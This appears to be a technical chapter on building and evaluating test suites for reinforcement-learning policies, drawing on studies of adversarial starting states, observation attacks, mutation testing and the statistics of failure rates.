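In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (2019), Ruderman, Everett and colleagues studied agents that have to find a goal in a three-dimensional maze they see from the inside. Such agents had recently matched human performance on average over randomly generated mazes. The researchers searched for maze layouts that made an agent fail and found some that were surprisingly simple. Other agents also failed in these mazes, including some with significantly different architectures.

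The mazes are simple, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the agents' failures. But a failure can transfer strongly or only slightly, so a team still has to measure the effect on its own task.

In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) tested starting states in six Overcooked kitchens, with one policy controlling both cooks. The game normally starts with empty counters and pots. The tester could make up to three changes, each placing an onion or a dish on a reachable counter or onions in a pot.

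To find harmful changes, they recorded ordinary games and used the network's gradients to estimate how much each change would reduce the probability of the actions the policy originally took. Gradients measure how strongly the network's output responds to each part of its input. They discarded changes that often occurred in the recorded games and combined the most harmful of the rest. The search needs access to the policy's network but very few extra games.

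They trained five agents with self-play and five with Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with a varied group of partners. For each agent, they found ten harmful starting states. To test transfer, they ran each agent from the 40 states found for the other four, playing 100 games of 800 steps from each state. For comparison, they also ran the agents from 40 randomly changed states.

The transferred states reduced the reward less than states aimed at the agent itself, but consistently more than random ones. They also did more harm than random changes limited to those the agent had rarely seen, so unfamiliar objects do not explain the whole effect.

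The extra harm from transfer may still have been modest, because random changes were already very damaging. Among self-play agents that had received further training, random changes cut the average reward by 74% to 96%, depending on the kitchen, and changes aimed at the agent cut it by 88% to 99%. Wang and Liu do not report how these agents performed on transferred states, but the small gap suggests that transfer could have added little further damage. The agents in each transfer test also used the same algorithm, so the experiment covers only transfer between seeds.

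The comparison is also uneven because producing a transferred state requires recorded games and gradient calculations on another agent, while a random state requires neither. The extra work is probably small here, but it would be large if finding each state took thousands of simulator runs.

### Comparing methods at equal cost

The runs needed to build a suite include those on candidates that the tester discarded. A team can divide this total among all the policies that will use the suite. For example, a tester might run 15 policies on 20,000 candidates (300,000 runs) and keep 1,000 cases. A new policy might then fail 40% of the suite and 1% of random cases.

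| Policies that will use the suite | Total runs per policy, including its share of the building cost | Failures from the suite | Failures from the same number of random runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 301,000 | 400 | 3,010 |
| 8 | 38,500 | 400 | 385 |
| 20 | 16,000 | 400 | 160 |

Starting with the eighth policy, the suite finds more failures than random testing. If the policy failed only 1 in 10,000 random cases, 301,000 random runs would find about 30 failures, and the suite would be worthwhile even for a single policy. The calculation leaves out the compute used to train the pool.

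It also counts failures, not distinct weaknesses, so the tester should group similar failures before comparing the methods.

Comparing the suite with a search aimed at the policy under test, such as the failure predictor or a trained adversary, is more demanding. The search will often find more failures because it can adapt to the policy, but the suite can still be useful if it finds many of the same weaknesses with less effort. Failures unlike anything in the suite are the most informative, since the team can add similar cases for testing later policies.

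The comparison is misleading if the targeted search is weak. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, tested policies against attackers that learn to distort a policy's observations within small limits. They trained one type of attacker, PA-AD, with 432 settings against policies from each of six training methods. The strongest 5% of settings, about 22 for each method, overlapped very little between methods. A tester who tuned the attacker on an old policy and reused those settings on a new one could therefore miss serious weaknesses.

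This experiment retrained the attacker against each policy, so it shows that good settings do not carry over. It does not measure whether an attacker trained on one policy can defeat another without retraining.

Testing with only one type of attacker can also be misleading. On the walking robot Walker2d, Andam and colleagues compared their method, Advis, with PA-ATLA, which trains a policy together with an adversary. The table gives the reward under the strongest attacker of each type.

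| Attacker | PA-ATLA policies | Advis policies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,781 | 4,627 |
| Robust SARSA | 1,624 | 3,190 |
| SA-RL | 4,701 | 2,155 |
| PA-AD | 3,737 | 3,620 |

Across all three attackers, the lowest reward of the PA-ATLA policies was below that of the Advis policies, but a tester who used only SA-RL would have concluded that the PA-ATLA policies were more than twice as robust. The exact ranking is uncertain because each method had only three training seeds and most of the reported standard deviations under attack exceed 1,000.

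Averaging over attackers can also hide the worst results. In another comparison of five agents, one that failed catastrophically against some attackers scored better on both mean and median than one that never did. Andam and colleagues recommend reporting the lowest result and the average over the worst few percent of attackers. Testers can do the same with groups of similar cases in a suite.

The full evaluation used 2,328 attackers per agent. Running it for all six methods took about 8,300 processor hours per robot. A smaller random sample of settings may be enough for many teams. In one test with Robust SARSA attackers, random samples of up to 56 settings never produced a stronger attack than the full set, but larger samples came closer to matching it.

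### Inspecting whether a failed case could arise in use

A case can be hard for every policy and still have no practical importance. For each group of similar failures, the tester should answer four questions:

- Is the state valid? A simulator may load a state in which two objects overlap or a joint bends too far.
- Can any policy succeed from it?
- Can the system reach it from an ordinary start, or could someone else put it there?
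- How often does something similar appear in logs from real use?

Wang and Liu designed their search with reachability in mind, since a cook can put an onion on a counter in an ordinary game. They also provide some evidence that agents can succeed from such states. In the Cross kitchen, self-play agents whose further training included changed starting states averaged 196 points from new states aimed at them, compared with 5 for agents given extra training from ordinary starts.

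A reachable state can still be very rare. If nothing similar appears in the logs, the tester can let several policies play from ordinary starts and record how close they come to the state. The tester can also make small changes to the case to see how narrow the weakness is. A policy that fails only when an onion is on one particular counter has a narrower weakness than one that fails with the onion almost anywhere.

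The tester should also watch the failed runs, because hard suites tend to collect cases that the oracle judges wrongly. Suppose 2% of candidates are truly hard, and the oracle wrongly fails most policies on another 1%. If the filter keeps both kinds equally often and removes nearly everything else, the oracle will be wrong about a third of the cases in the suite, or close to it. Language benchmarks have a similar excess of disputed questions.

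Inspecting every failure may take too long, but a small random sample gives only a rough upper limit on the share that are invalid. If a tester inspects 30 failures and finds them all valid, up to about 10% of all the failures could still be invalid. If exactly 10% were invalid, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

### Planting known faults

In mutation testing, software engineers check their tests by deliberately putting faults into a program and counting how many the tests detect. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues, 2023) adapts this method to reinforcement learning in a framework called RLMutation.

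They defined 11 kinds of fault, drawing on catalogues of real bugs. Some corrupt the information an agent receives in training, for example by adding noise to the reward or repeating the previous observation. Others are coding mistakes, such as not recording that an episode has ended. The rest change the network's activation function or the optimiser that adjusts its weights.

Tambon and colleagues trained agents on CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, and LunarLander, in which a spacecraft lands between two flags. They used PPO, deep Q-learning and A2C, an algorithm related to PPO. For each combination of task, algorithm and fault, they trained 20 agents with different seeds, along with 20 healthy agents for comparison.

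An unlucky seed can lower an agent's reward just as a fault can, so the result depends on the rule for deciding that a test has detected a fault. They compared three rules:

- The ratio rule pairs each faulty agent with a healthy one. It requires the faulty agent to earn less than 90% of the healthy agent's reward in at least 80% of the pairs.
- The reward test checks for a clear statistical difference between the rewards of the two groups.
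- The distance test checks whether the rewards of faulty and healthy agents differ more than those of healthy agents differ among themselves.

The table shows how many of the 12 faults each rule detected in the original task. There were 11 kinds of fault, and one had two versions.

| Task and algorithm | Ratio rule | Reward test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, PPO | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| CartPole, A2C | 7 | 10 | 12 |
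| LunarLander, PPO | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The distance test found the most faults, but that does not prove it is the best rule. The test repeatedly draws ten agents from the same groups of 20, so the draws are not independent evidence. A tester can check for false alarms by comparing two groups of healthy policies, where the test should find no fault.

Tambon and colleagues then changed two physical properties of each task, such as the masses of the cart and the pole. They looked for the largest changes that kept the healthy agents' rewards statistically similar to those in the original task. For PPO on CartPole, three faults that the reward test had missed in the original task each showed up in three of four changed versions. None of the four versions exposed the fault that repeated the previous observation.

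Detection also depends on which conditions the tester changes. In LunarLander, a change to the activation function of PPO agents was detected in four of eight versions of the environment. All four had weaker gravity, and where gravity was close to its original value, detection also required a more powerful side engine. A suite with only stronger gravity would have missed this fault.

The easiest faults are of little use for judging a suite. With the reward test, every version of both tasks exposed six of them, including an incorrect loss function. Combining two faults often made detection harder. Of 35 combinations across the reward and distance tests, 22 escaped detection in at least one version that had exposed one of the two faults on its own.

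This method takes 240 training runs per algorithm and task, with 20 agents for each of 12 faults, which is reasonable for CartPole but not for a policy that trains for 200 million steps. Faulty training may also produce a policy that is weak everywhere, and detecting such a policy does not show that a suite can find a weakness limited to one situation.

Damaging a finished policy takes less work. The tester might delay its actions by one step whenever the speed is high, or hide objects that approach from the left. The most useful faults hardly affect the results of random testing but clearly raise the failure rate on the suite. Each damaged policy should run on the same cases as its undamaged version, because the difference between two undamaged policies could be larger than the effect of the fault.

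A test suite can be too hard for this check. Held-out policies already failed about 94% of Betten and colleagues' Space Invaders cases, so even a fault that made a policy fail every case would raise its failure rate by only about six points.

### Weaknesses that the whole pool shares

If the whole pool shares a weakness, the tester may have discarded every case that exposes it, because no policy passed those cases. Held-out policies with the same weakness will not reveal that these cases are missing, because they run only on the cases that remain. The tester can look for the missing cases by trying a planning program, a human player or policies from another algorithm on a sample of the discarded ones. A targeted search can also expose a shared weakness, as it did when it found the ring strategy against KataGo.

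### A new policy that differs from the pool

A new policy may pass most of a suite because it behaves differently from the policies in the pool, yet fail in situations they handled easily. A low failure rate on the suite alone therefore doesn't show that the new policy is a real improvement.

Including easier cases lets the tester check whether the difficulty scores predict the new policy's failures. If the policy fails 5% of the cases that one in five pool policies failed and 50% of the cases that four in five failed, the scores predict its failures well. If it fails 20% of both groups, the scores don't predict its failures, and the tester should rely more on random testing and a targeted search.

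### Reading a suite's failure rate as a rate in use

A driving suite might have 10 cases on ice and 90 in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a lorry. If the ice situation occurs in 1 of 1,000 drives in actual use and the pedestrian situation in 1 of 100,000, a policy that fails only on ice fails 10% of the suite and crashes once in 1,000 drives, while a policy that fails only with the pedestrian fails 90% of the suite but crashes once in 100,000 drives.

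The second policy fails nine times as many test cases as the first but crashes a hundredth as often in use. The tester can estimate the crash rate in use with random testing or importance sampling, and should report the suite's failure rate only alongside the rule that selected the cases.

### Training on the suite and ageing

After a team trains a policy on a test suite, a low failure rate on that suite may only mean that the policy has learned those cases, so the team needs new cases to test it. In Wang and Liu's experiments, the improved agents had trained from five states found by the search and five random ones. In all six kitchens, a new search still found states that reduced their reward more than random changes did. In the Cross kitchen, for example, self-play agents averaged 460 points from the ordinary start, 279 after random changes and 196 from the new targeted states.

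A team can hold part of the suite out of training. If a policy fails 5% of the training cases and 35% of the held-out ones, it has learned the training cases without fixing the underlying weakness. The held-out cases should cover different situations, since slight variations on the training cases would make the policy look better than it is.

Using a suite to choose between policies makes its results less reliable, though more slowly than training on it does. Suppose 20 equally good policies each have a 40% chance of failing any case in a suite of 100, independently of each other. The lowest of their 20 failure rates will average about 31% by luck alone. The team needs new cases to get a fair estimate of the chosen policy's failure rate.

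Test suites also become less useful as policies improve and simulators change. After a simulator update, the team should rerun an old policy whose results were saved. If the randomness is fixed, any difference in the results means that the update changed the test. When new policies pass nearly every case, the team should generate new cases with a newer pool of policies and keep the old cases as a quick check for weaknesses that return.
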